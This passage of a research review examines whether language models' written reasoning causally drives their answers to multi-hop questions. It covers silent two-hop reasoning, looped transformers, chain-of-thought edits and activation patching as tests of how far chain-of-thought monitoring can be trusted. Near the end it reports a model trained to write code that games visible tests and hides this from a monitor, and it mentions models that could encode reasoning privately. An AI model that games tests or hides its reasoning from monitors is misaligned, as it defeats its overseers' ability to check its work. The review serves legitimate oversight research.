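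At least some of the correct answers that models give without writing the bridge probably come from combining the two facts. OLMo 7B is a small open model whose training data is public, so the researchers could check every sequence it was trained on. They found 110 questions for which the model learned both facts at some point but the subject and answer never appeared together in those sequences. It answered 13 correctly at some stage of training, and in 12 of those cases it began to do so only after it had learned both facts.

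### Combining facts that no model had seen before

Filters of this kind can't exclude every shortcut in a commercial model, because its training data is secret. Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the facts. For example, a character named Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They made 693 such chains and fine-tuned (further trained) four models on them: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

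For 450 of the chains, the models trained on the single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, so that they could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, they trained only on the single facts, in 30 paraphrases each. The test was whether they could answer the two-hop questions about these 243 chains.

All four models recalled the single facts and did well when they reasoned in writing, but they performed at chance when they answered without it. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability of the correct answer without written reasoning, which was about the same as that of an answer taken at random from another question. By the necessity argument, nearly all the success with a chain of thought here depended on the written reasoning.

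Storing the facts in the wrong order, with Russ's marriage in a later layer than Hay's birthplace, doesn't seem to explain the models' low silent accuracy. If facts were spread evenly through the layers, this would happen only about half the time, so silent accuracy should be about 50%, well above what the models achieved. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training the first facts into the early layers and the second facts into later ones, but accuracy stayed near chance. Training the network to represent the bridge at an early layer didn't help either.

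Three changes did help the models answer without writing the bridge. They could combine two invented facts if both had appeared in the same training document, or if both were in the prompt. They could also combine one invented fact with one from their original training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language without first writing "Python".

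These results show that models can link at least some facts silently, but it is hard to extrapolate from either their successes or their failures. A model might do well on real questions because the two facts appeared in the same training document, and badly on questions about invented facts because fine-tuning stores facts differently from ordinary training. Balesni and colleagues conclude that researchers should test monitoring directly, on agents doing realistic tasks.

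### Newer models can do more

The models in these two studies are now old. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tests more recent ones, up to Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. A typical question is which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The bridge is 86 and the answer is radon.

Greenblatt used ordinary facts but combined them in unusual ways, such as asking for the Nobel Prize winner in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Always guessing the most common answer to a type of question would be right less than 5% of the time. Greenblatt also excluded phrases that a model could treat as another name for the bridge, such as "the 17th US president", because texts introduce Andrew Johnson that way so often that finding him hardly counts as a hop.

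OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. The table gives the results for two later models. In the "counting" columns, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question in the prompt.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, counting | Three hops | Three hops, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

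On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Newer models weren't always better, since Claude Opus 4 outperformed its successor, Opus 4.5.

Many of the bridges in these questions are numbers, as in the SOCRATES questions about years, which the best models of 2024 answered correctly about 6% of the time. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gain is large enough that prompting alone is unlikely to explain it. If Gemini 3 Pro can answer 60% of two-hop questions without writing the bridge, the necessity argument can apply to at most 40% of them.

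The numbers in the counting filler contain no information about the question, and the experimenter supplies them, so they can't carry intermediate results from the network's late layers back to its early ones. They only give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel. Yet they nearly doubled Gemini's accuracy on three hops, and repeating the question several times worked about as well. Rows of dots hadn't helped in the 2022 experiments by Wei and colleagues. In newer models, part of the benefit of a chain of thought may come from the extra room to compute, regardless of what the words say. A fairer baseline for the necessity argument is a silent answer with filler of similar length.

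In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without writing out their reasoning by 2026. The easier of Gao's two test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The harder one asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is lead. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time. Testing Gemini only without filler would have suggested that it usually needs to write out the intermediate steps to answer this question.

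The Gemini figures may be off because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt had to start the answer for it and count any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, which may have lowered its score. There is also a small chance that hidden reasoning raised it. The scores also depend on which facts are tested. On a subset of better-known facts, Opus 4 scored 52% instead of 31%, while Gemini scored 53% instead of 60%.

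### What makes silent ability grow

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what causes models to get better at answering without a chain of thought. One of the factors it identifies is the perplexity of the base model, which is the model before developers train it to follow instructions. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For N tokens, it is

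PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

OpenAI found that models are better at silent reasoning, meaning reasoning without writing out the steps, when they are built on a base model with lower perplexity, and that some changes to the architecture also help. A perplexity of 8 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

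draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and urges all leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models. Lower perplexity is the main thing developers aim for in the first stage of training, so silent ability would then grow as a side effect of ordinary progress. It is less clear what produces it. Perplexity usually falls when developers use more data, larger networks or better methods, and a correlation can't separate these causes.

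The other half of the OpenAI study is about controllability, which is how far a model can deliberately shape its chain of thought. Controllability can increase with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI treats silent ability and controllability as imperfect indicators of how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning. Based on both, it expects monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. For multi-hop questions, this means that when a model writes a correct bridge, it is increasingly likely that it could have answered without writing it.

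It is also hard to measure how well models answer without written reasoning outside short factual questions. *Estimating no-CoT task completion time horizons* sorts tasks by how long they take people. A reader noticed that, without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 did well on tasks that take under a minute and on hour-long tasks, but poorly on five-minute tasks. If longer tasks only required more steps, accuracy should fall steadily with length, so some of the hour-long tasks may be easier to answer without working through them.

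### Looped transformers

An ordinary transformer runs each of its layers once per token. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, and each round starts from the previous round's activations. A block of four layers run six times performs 24 layers of computation with the stored parameters of only four.

This matters for multi-hop questions because if a bridge appears too late for the layer that stores the next fact, that layer can use it when it runs again in the next round. Writing the bridge would also make it available to that layer, but here no text appears. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes tracking how many steps a system can take in sequence without passing through something people can read. Developers can calculate this from a system's design before training, though Redwood recommends using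 it alongside measurements of silent ability.

*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) shows a small looped transformer following a chain of ten relations. The model runs a block of four layers six times, and it learned its facts from an artificial world. Each question names the starting entity and the relations but not the entities in between, and the model's only training target was the final answer. Probes could still read the bridge entities from its activations, where they appeared in the order of the chain.

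To test whether the network used them, the researchers stopped it at the start of a round and found the furthest entity that it had reached. They then took a second question with a different starting entity but the same remaining relations, and copied across only the part of the activation that identifies the entity:

h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

Here h is the activation in the original run, h_donor is the activation from the second question, and P keeps only the directions that the probe uses to tell entities apart. This change, made at a single token position, switched the final answer to the one implied by the replacement in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the round.

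Two controls support this. When the replacement came from a question that had reached the same entity by a different path, the model kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases. From the second round onwards, the real replacement produced the replacement's answer 68 to 82 percentage points more often than a random change of the same size did. In the first round, random changes produced that answer about half the time, so the effect there is less specific.

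When the researchers intervened in rounds two to four, the next two entities in the chain changed to match the replacement after one more round in 81% to 98% of cases. The third did so in 31% to 71%, and the fourth hardly changed. So one round, a single run through four layers, can cover two hops and sometimes three. After interventions in the first four rounds, the new final answer almost never appeared before the fifth. This is consistent with the network working along the chain, and makes it unlikely that the replacement already contained the answer.

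In a related experiment on single facts, the facts also became readable earlier in a looped network. With eight rounds, half of the readable information was available after 23% to 61% of the network's depth, compared with 65% to 92% in single-pass networks with the same number of parameters. The more facts a network had to store, the later they became readable. Looping might therefore help with multi-hop questions both by repeating the layers and by finding the bridge sooner.

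The researchers caution that results from artificial tasks may not carry over to models trained on ordinary text. However, draganover cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model, is a looped transformer. If the report is correct, the argument by Korbak and colleagues that long reasoning has to pass through the text is weaker for that model.

### Why writing the bridge helps

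A network without loops has to complete both hops in one pass if it answers without writing the bridge. If it writes the bridge first, it can use an entire pass to find John Lennon. The last layer turns the result into a token, and the name goes back in at the first layer, like any other word in the prompt. The early layers then gather facts associated with the name, as they do for any well-known name. When the model writes the answer, every layer can use the name for the second hop.

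Yang and colleagues conjectured that the gap they measured arises because an unwritten bridge may form too late or too weakly, whereas a written one is clear from the start. Writing the bridge also commits the model to a single candidate, which helps if the candidate is right. This commitment would help explain why nearly all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures included a wrong written bridge.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested how early the bridge has to be present in the model. The experiments used small open models and questions such as who is head of state of the country a person is a citizen of. Shi ran the model on the sentence "This is about Japan" and recorded its activation at the country's name, then inserted this activation at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of [person]", one layer at a time.

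The insertion worked at layers 2 to 10 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and at layers 6 to 12 in Qwen3-8B, but failed at late layers. Where it worked, it raised second-hop accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%. Naming the country in the question gave 22–34%, so the insertion achieved most of the gain that naming it did, though neither made the models reliable.

Shi also blocked attention to the bridge from a given layer onwards, to find when the network stops using it. In Qwen2.5-7B, blocking it from layer 24 preserved at least 90% of the correct answers. So the second hop uses the bridge from the middle of the network until near the end. If the bridge forms only halfway through this stretch, the earlier layers that need it can't use it, but a written name is available to all of them.

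These experiments didn't involve a chain of thought, so they support the explanation only indirectly, but they do show that a poor internal representation of the bridge limits how well models answer without writing it. When Shi inserted a clean representation of the correct bridge into Qwen2.5-7B, the model combined facts from its original training 68% of the time, compared with 51% on its own. It still got about a third of the questions wrong, so a better representation doesn't fix every error.

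The same study also offers an explanation for the failures with fine-tuned facts. After fine-tuning on a person's new citizenship, models could name the new country 97% to 100% of the time and could name most of the heads of state, but they answered only about 30% of the questions that combined the two facts correctly. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the representation of the phrase for the person's country was still closer to the old country than to the new one in 62% of cases. Shi's explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to output the new country's name, but the second hop needs a representation it can use in the middle layers.

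When Shi replaced that representation with one of the new country, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting a representation of the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. Shi then built this requirement into the training, and the model combined newly learned facts 71% of the time, compared with 54% for facts it already had.

This suggests that at least some of the failures Balesni and colleagues found come from how fine-tuning stores facts, not from an inability to link them. But Shi's method relies on the model already having a representation of the bridge. It can't explain the case of Russ and Hay as directly, because Hay was invented and the model had no earlier representation of her to copy.

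### Does the text mainly help the model to recall facts?

A rival explanation is that models can link facts with little trouble but have difficulty retrieving them. Writing a sentence about Lennon would then help by making facts connected with him easier to recall, and other sentences about him might help nearly as much. The necessity argument would still show that the text matters, but the written bridge would be a retrieval cue rather than a step in the reasoning.

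Some results fit this account well. The models that couldn't combine Russ's marriage with Hay's birthplace succeeded when both facts were in the prompt, so they didn't have to recall either one. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it might need, such as every physics laureate by year. With the tables and the question repeated, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly without a chain of thought, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. No model could answer four-hop questions from memory. But looking things up in a table requires only matching strings, so the tables may have made the facts easier to link as well as to recall.

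Poor recall of individual facts can't be the whole difficulty. SOCRATES counts only questions for which the model knows both facts, and the fine-tuned models had learned theirs almost perfectly. In each case the model could retrieve the second fact when the question named the bridge, but often couldn't when it had to find the bridge itself. The recall explanation can still fit these results if models struggle to retrieve facts about something unnamed. But then it hardly differs from the layer explanation, because in both, writing the name helps by identifying the bridge.

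Another pair of tests by Greenblatt provides the clearest evidence against the simpler version. In one, models had to add two recalled numbers, such as the age at which someone died and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. With the question repeated five times, Opus 4.5 gave the right sum 85.7% of the time. In the other, they had to add numbers of a similar kind and name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Opus 4.5 was right 7.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro, with counting, 36.0%. Any such model knows the periodic table. The second test was so much harder because the model had to look up an element by a number that it had only just worked out and hadn't written down.

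## Does the answer change when the written bridge is edited?

To test how the bridge's name affects the answer, experimenters can change only that name in the chain of thought and let the model continue. This is more direct than comparing answers with and without a chain of thought, which measures the effect of the whole text. In one experiment with invented facts, a small model's answer followed the edit nearly nine times out of ten. Large models, however, usually correct errors that experimenters insert into arithmetic. Neither result directly shows how a model reached its original answer.

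### Editing the "Imagine" answer

A model might write the chain of thought "John Lennon performed 'Imagine'. His spouse was Yoko Ono. So the answer is Yoko Ono." The experimenter replaces "John Lennon" with "Bono", deletes everything after the first sentence and has the model continue. The model must be able to name the new performer's spouse, so that the experimenter knows beforehand which answer the edit implies, in this case Ali Hewson.

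If the model now answers "Ali Hewson", that is a flip to target, and if it still answers "Yoko Ono", the answer is unchanged. Any other response, such as Lennon's first wife, Cynthia, or a refusal, counts as a change to something else. As with the swap of Texas for California, only a flip to target shows that the content of the edited name influenced the answer.

The experimenter deletes the later sentences because the model could otherwise copy "Yoko Ono" from them. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) identifies this copying as a flaw in experiments that corrupt the reasoning text. An answer may seem to depend on the reasoning when it depends only on a statement of the answer within it. Changing the last sentence to "So the answer is Ali Hewson" would have the same flaw, because a changed answer would show only that the model copies the last line.

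Other text edits work differently:

- Truncation cuts the text short and asks for the answer straight away. Cutting before the first sentence gives a silent answer.
- Deletion removes one sentence and keeps the rest.
- An inserted mistake makes a sentence wrong, often without fixing beforehand which answer should follow.
- Resampling cuts the text at a chosen step and has the model write many continuations from there. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so a single continuation might give a different answer by chance.

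*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates the question of whether a model needs its written reasoning, which truncation and deletion test, from the question of whether a wrong step constrains what the model writes next. A model might not need Lennon's name in the text to answer "Yoko Ono", yet still answer "Ali Hewson" when Lennon's name is replaced with Bono's.

### Truncation and inserted mistakes in 2023

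Lanham and colleagues ran both tests on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain of thought short after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

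For the second test, another model introduced a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The edit changed 24% to 20%, so the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. As 6% wasn't among the options, it chose 4.67%. The model's calculation followed the edit, but its final answer alone wouldn't have shown this. Multiple-choice questions are therefore awkward for measuring how often an edit changes the answer to the one it implies.

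The researchers summarised each test in a score that is zero if the answer never changes. For inserted mistakes, it ranged from 0.07 on the easiest science questions to 0.52 on AQuA. The score was not closely related to how much the chain of thought improved accuracy. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, writing out the reasoning lowered accuracy from 71% to 66%, but inserted mistakes changed the answer more than on five of the sets where the reasoning helped. The written reasoning can therefore influence answers without improving them, so the necessity argument doesn't capture all of the model's dependence on it.

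On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning than smaller ones did, possibly because they can answer more of the questions without it. Models also depended less on it for easier versions of an addition task, which fits that explanation.

### Models that repair the mistake

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) altered a number in correct solutions to maths word problems and checked by hand that the error would spoil the answer if the model carried it through. They then examined how GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B continued the solutions. Sometimes the model pointed out the mistake and corrected it, which Yee and colleagues call faithful recovery. In other cases, which they call unfaithful recovery, the model reached the right answer without mentioning any error, although the written reasoning no longer supported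 that answer.

All three models recovered more often when the error added 101 to a number than when it added 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 made more repairs that its text acknowledged and fewer silent ones, while the other two models mainly made more silent repairs. GPT-4 was best at repairing numbers that had already appeared correctly in the question or the reasoning. It did worse on newly calculated numbers, and worst when the same wrong number appeared twice.

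If names behave like numbers, these results could help in choosing a replacement for Lennon. The model would probably correct Napoleon, but it might accept Paul McCartney more readily than Bono. McCartney has married three times, though, so his name doesn't imply a single answer. If Lennon's name appears twice in the text, changing both mentions should make the model less likely to correct the edit.

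Newer and larger models repair most arithmetic errors. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a GSM8K problem, either correct or with an arithmetic error inserted. The error reduced accuracy from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B and from 96% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.2 lost seven percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost none.

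In one problem, a boy with 14 buttons receives 42 more, and the edited solution gave the total as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27. In another, Gemini 3 Flash called the wrong figure a typo and recalculated it. Mistral Large proposed to review the solution carefully and then used the right figure, but never said which number was wrong. The experiment also included a form of deletion, in which the solution skipped some steps and went straight to "Therefore, the answer is:". This lowered the models' accuracy by only two percentage points on average.

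The solutions in that study came from the dataset, and a model might treat its own text differently. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited text that the models had written in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They tested nine open reasoning models on 1,157 problems in maths, science and logic that all nine had solved. They intervened at five points in each chain of thought, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and sampled eight continuations each time. The seven interventions included a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a harmless paraphrase.

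In most conditions, the models still answered nearly every problem correctly in a majority of the eight continuations. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. Recovery typically began with the model expressing doubt. One model, given an invented rule about multiplying by nine, wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. Doubtful sentences became more common immediately after an edit and returned to their usual frequency within about five sentences. Adding "Wait" after the edit also helped models recover, especially when the inserted text was the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic.

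The paraphrase reduced accuracy most consistently, even though it preserved the meaning. It removed expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style, often writing much less. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing made little difference, and concluded that the model's wording didn't encode useful hidden information. A drop in accuracy after a paraphrase isn't good evidence that a reasoning model's wording does, because the new style may lead the model to check its work less.

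### Edits that imply a particular answer

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane ran the closest experiment to replacing Lennon with Bono. They gave two small models a list of facts about entities with made-up names and asked questions that required two to six hops. The models had to write the entity at each step. The researchers then replaced one of these entities, deleted the text after it and let the model continue.

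Editing the written bridge flipped the answer to the target in 88.2% of 873 edits for Qwen3-4B and 67.6% of edits for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The edits covered only runs in which the model had originally answered correctly and in the right format: 224 of 250 questions for the larger model and 120 for the smaller one. Using made-up names rules out shortcuts learned in training, but the prompt still contained the facts for the original chain, so the models could have found the original answer there without using what they had written. On the same questions, patching the network's activations flipped the answer less often than editing the text.

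In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) edited structured intermediate steps instead of bridge entities. In one of their four tasks, a model checks a claim by answering yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule turns those answers into a verdict. In another, the model records the value of each variable as a short program runs, then predicts the output. The researchers therefore always know the correct result after an edit.

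The researchers calculated two scores for each model:

F_ID = share of cases where C(m) = y

F_Strong = share of cases where C(m) = y and C(m\*) = y\*

Here m is the working the model wrote, y is its answer and C is the rule that derives an answer from the working. The asterisks mark the edited working and the answer the model gave after the edit. The first score measures whether the answer agrees with the working. The second also requires the new answer to agree with the edited working.

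Across 12 models, answers agreed with the working both before and after the edit about 18 to 23 percentage points less often than they agreed with the original working on three of the four tasks. In the fact-checking task, the average rates were 49% for both versions and 72% for the original. The models could judge 82% of these claims correctly without any working, so they had another way to reach the verdict. The largest gap was in the programming task, where a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answers agreed with the original working 74% of the time but with both versions only 16% of the time. The model could probably work out the result from the program itself and ignore the edited values. The strongest models had much smaller gaps on a chemistry-marking task, where the grade is hard to get without adding up the marks.

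A model may also fail to follow an edit because it can't apply the rule. Somov and colleagues therefore had the models pass their working to a program that applied the rule for them. The gap fell below three percentage points in most cases, which they take as evidence that much of it came from difficulty with the rule. But the program sees only the working, so the answer can no longer come straight from the question. Either effect could explain the smaller gap. The same ambiguity would arise with "Imagine" if a model didn't know whom Bono married, because it couldn't change its answer to "Ali Hewson" however much it relied on the written name.

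Instructions to trust the edited working had mixed effects. The strongest was to treat it as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". For Qwen3 8B, this raised the second score from 52% to 63% on chemistry marking but lowered it from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. Training the model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised the chemistry score to 73% but didn't improve the fact-checking score.

### Testing individual steps

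A chain of thought can include many steps that hardly affect the answer, alongside one that does. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to estimate when nine open models had settled on an answer. They then tested steps where the written reasoning continued but the lens reading hardly changed. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut the text at one of these steps than when they cut it at a random step. A random cut may fall before the model has settled, so this comparison shows only that these steps matter less than the average step. In a more direct test, replacing these steps with other text changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps did more harm.

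These results suggest that much of a long chain of thought has no effect on the answer, but the sentence that names a bridge could still be essential. In a short response to a two-hop question, that sentence usually comes before the answer, while the steps that Li and colleagues identified as having no effect come mostly after the model has settled on an answer.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimate how much each step affects every later one. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one piece of the question or the reasoning at a time and measures how probable the model then finds each remaining piece of its original output. It fits the results to a linear equation:

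S_t = γ_t + Σ β_{i,t} I_i

S_t is the average log probability of the tokens in step t. I_i is 1 if the earlier piece i is present and 0 if removed. The coefficient β_{i,t} is the importance of piece i for step t, and γ_t is a constant. Resampling would show which other answers the model might have given, but the model would have to generate many new continuations. AttriCoT only scores existing text, so it needs much less computation.

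In the "Imagine" example, a deletion test would miss the effect of the bridge if it looked only at the final answer instead of at every step. If we remove the sentence about Lennon, "His spouse was Yoko Ono" may become much less probable, because "his" no longer refers to anyone. But "So the answer is Yoko Ono" would remain very probable, because the sentence before it still names her.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets. They removed the steps that each method ranked most important and measured how far the probability of later steps fell. AttriCoT did much better than asking the models to rank the steps. On GSM8K, one model's own ranking scored 107 at best, compared with 231 for AttriCoT. The comparison favours AttriCoT, though, because AttriCoT's own scores come from removing steps.

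Of these experiments, only Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's used multi-hop factual questions, with made-up facts supplied in the prompt. Yee and colleagues used only mathematics, as did Aravindan and Kejriwal. The others covered a mix of subjects, such as science, logic and programming, but none replaced a bridge entity. Together, the experiments therefore provide little direct evidence about questions like the "Imagine" one, where the model has to recall both facts from its training.

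### An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the text was idle

*Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for auditing AI agents, changes a step in an agent's reasoning and compares the new answer with the old one. More similar answers get a lower faithfulness score, and the framework treats very similar ones as a sign of "causal decoupling" between the reasoning and the result. This inference fails when two routes lead to the same answer.

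Suppose the question supports the answer "Yoko Ono" with strength q, through either a silent lookup or a shortcut, and the written bridge supports the spouse of whoever it names with strength t. Suppose also that the model gives the answer with the most support.

| Written bridge | Support for Yoko Ono | Support for Ali Hewson |
|---|---|---|
| John Lennon | q + t | 0 |
| Deleted | q | 0 |
| Bono | q | t |

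If q is 3 and t is 2, the model answers "Yoko Ono" in all three cases, even though the text supplied two fifths of the original support. Blocking the route from the question wouldn't change the answer either, because the written "John Lennon" would still support "Yoko Ono" with strength 2. This is overdetermination, the difficulty with mixed arrangements mentioned earlier.

An edit can change the probabilities of the possible answers even when the model's answer stays the same. In this simple model, "Yoko Ono" leads "Ali Hewson" by q + t before the edit and by q − t after it, so the lead shrinks by 2t however strong the other route is. If we treat these strengths as contributions to the log odds, an experimenter could measure that change from the probabilities of the two names.

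A real network may not add up its evidence this way. If two sentences are each enough to make the answer almost certain, removing either one would barely change the answer's probability. AttriCoT normally removes one piece at a time, so it could give both sentences low scores. A version that also removes pairs still fits a linear equation, which can't express that either sentence alone is enough. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues acknowledge that linear equations limit the method.

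Repairs can also hide dependence on the written bridge. Suppose an edit changes the bridge to "Bono performed 'Imagine'" and the model writes, "Wait, that was John Lennon. His spouse was Yoko Ono." The answer is unchanged, but it may still depend entirely on the written bridge, because the model wrote the correct name again before answering. This could have happened in many of the recoveries that von Recum and colleagues recorded, since they did not limit how much the models could write after the edit.

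So experimenters also need to read what the model writes after the edit. If it writes "Bono performed 'Imagine'. His spouse was Yoko Ono", it must have found Ono without using the edited name. This is good evidence that the model had a second route to the answer after the edit, but it doesn't show how much the model relied on that route before the edit. Asking for the answer immediately after the edited sentence prevents the model from correcting the name in writing, though it could still do so internally.

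### A flip can exaggerate dependence

The same simple model shows how an editing test can also overstate the need for the written name. If q is 2 and t is 3, replacing Lennon with Bono changes the answer to "Ali Hewson". But if the name were deleted, the question alone would still produce "Yoko Ono". The changed answer therefore shows that the written name can outweigh the question when the two conflict, but not that the model needed the name to reach its original answer.

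The edit might create an influence that the original text didn't have. A model could find the answer, Yoko Ono, internally and write a sentence about Lennon only because explanations usually include one. If an experimenter then changes Lennon to Bono, the model may follow the new name because it has learned to write consistent text. GPT-4o mini could surely add 42 and 14, but it accepted an incorrect total of 54 when the text supplied it.

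Dependence, as defined earlier, has two parts: the written bridge causes the answer, and the answer would follow the bridge if someone changed it. A flip to target establishes the second part, but it supports the first only if the model used the original text in much the same way as the edited text. This is more plausible when the model can't answer silently, because it then has no other obvious way to reach the original answer.

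### Training a model to depend on its text

How much an answer depends on the written reasoning can change with training. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward models for writing chains of thought that are informative about what comes next. For each prompt, they sample several chains and outputs, then calculate how probable each output would be after every one of the chains. The reward for output i is

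r_i = (1/|o_i|) [ log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log( (1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k) ) ]

where x is the prompt, z_i is the chain that came before output o_i, |o_i| is the output's length in tokens, n is the number of samples and π is the probability the model assigns. The reward is zero if the output would be equally probable after any of the chains. It is positive if its own chain makes it more probable than the chains do on average. In effect, the method replaces the whole text and measures how much the output depends on it.

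A model could raise this reward by inventing a private code, such as writing "Bono" to mean Lennon. To discourage this, the researchers penalise the model for changing which outputs it gives after a given chain. They also concentrate the training on the least informative chains, so that a few very informative ones can't account for all the improvement.

After this training, models more often wrote reasoning that affected their final answer, even when nothing had damaged their chains of thought beforehand. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a Qwen2.5 model that had learned to write code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and to conceal this in its reasoning. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught 1.4% of these cases before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. When the researchers rewarded the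 model for length instead, the monitor caught 3.9%, so longer text explains little of the gain.

The method might have little effect on an easy question like the "Imagine" one. If every sampled chain names John Lennon and every output is "Yoko Ono", that output is about equally probable after any chain. The reward is then close to zero, even if the answer depends entirely on Lennon's name. The model learns only from prompts where different chains lead to different outputs.

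Anwar and colleagues describe two ways training can make a chain more informative. In what they call revelation, the model behaves as before but writes down more of what it is doing. In replacement, both its reasoning and its behaviour change. A model that used to get from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono by a shortcut might now mention the shortcut, or it might now rely on the name it writes. If its answers follow an edited bridge after such training, we can't infer that they would have done so before.

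## Does the answer change when the bridge is swapped inside the network?

Experimenters can also swap the bridge in the model's activations without changing the written reasoning. Suppose a model has written "John Lennon performed 'Imagine'". The experimenter replaces the activations at "John Lennon" in one layer with those at the performer's name from another run, in which the model wrote "Bono". The text still names Lennon, but from that layer onwards the network has Bono's activations at that position. If the model then answers "Ali Hewson", who is Bono's wife, it must have used the activations at the written name.

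Two 2026 studies patched activations at the reasoning text in the same small model, Qwen3-4B, with apparently contradictory results. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that the answer flipped to the target 77% of the time, while Sathyanarayanan and colleagues measured the text's influence as exactly zero. The first result is much better evidence about written bridges, because the second experiment used reasoning that the model hadn't written and didn't give the model a competing bridge to follow.

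### Swapping one step of a lookup

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane ran this test on the same questions they used for their text edits. In each question, a model follows a chain of made-up facts listed in the prompt and writes one name per step. They used 50 questions of each length, from two to six hops.

For each step, the researchers made a second version of the prompt with one fact changed, so that the step led to a different name. The original prompt already contained the facts needed to continue from that name, so they knew which answer the new name implied. The swap then went as follows:

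1. The model answered the altered question, and the researchers recorded the activations at the tokens where it wrote the new name.
2. They reran the original prompt and reasoning up to the end of the same step. At one layer, they replaced the activations at the original name with the recorded ones.
3. The model wrote the remaining steps and the answer.

A step counted as "causally load-bearing" if the model gave the answer that the new name implied. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, this happened in 76.9% of 851 swaps at layer 8 and 78.3% at layer 4.

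The effect disappeared by layer 20. Later tokens get information from the name through attention at each layer, so a swap at layer 20 changes only what they can get after that layer. They therefore seem to get all the information they use from the name in roughly the first 20 layers. This fits *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), which compares the intermediate values in a chain of thought to program variables that later steps read.

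Qwen3-4B's rate stayed between 75% and 79% as the number of hops increased. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B reached 54.8% at its best middle layer, and its rate fell from 68.4% on two-hop questions to 29.7% on six-hop questions. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the smaller model's written steps become narration as the task gets harder.

Another explanation for the fall is that the model makes mistakes after the swap. On a six-hop question, it may have to complete five more lookups to reach the target, and a weak model could fail at any of them. The text edits support this explanation, because their flip rate was only 9 to 19 percentage points higher than the swap's across the same range. At six hops, even a visible change of name flipped fewer than half of the answers.

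Some of the text edits must have changed the last step, which names the answer itself. The 250 questions contain only 750 earlier steps, yet the researchers made 873 edits on Qwen3-4B's 224 usable runs. If they edited the last step in every usable run, those edits make up about a quarter of the total and half of the two-hop cases. After such an edit, the model only has to copy the name onto the answer line, so a flip doesn't show that it used a bridge. The swaps covered nearly the same cases, and the published averages don't separate the last step from the earlier ones. The rate for bridges alone could therefore differ from 76.9%.

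### What the controls rule out

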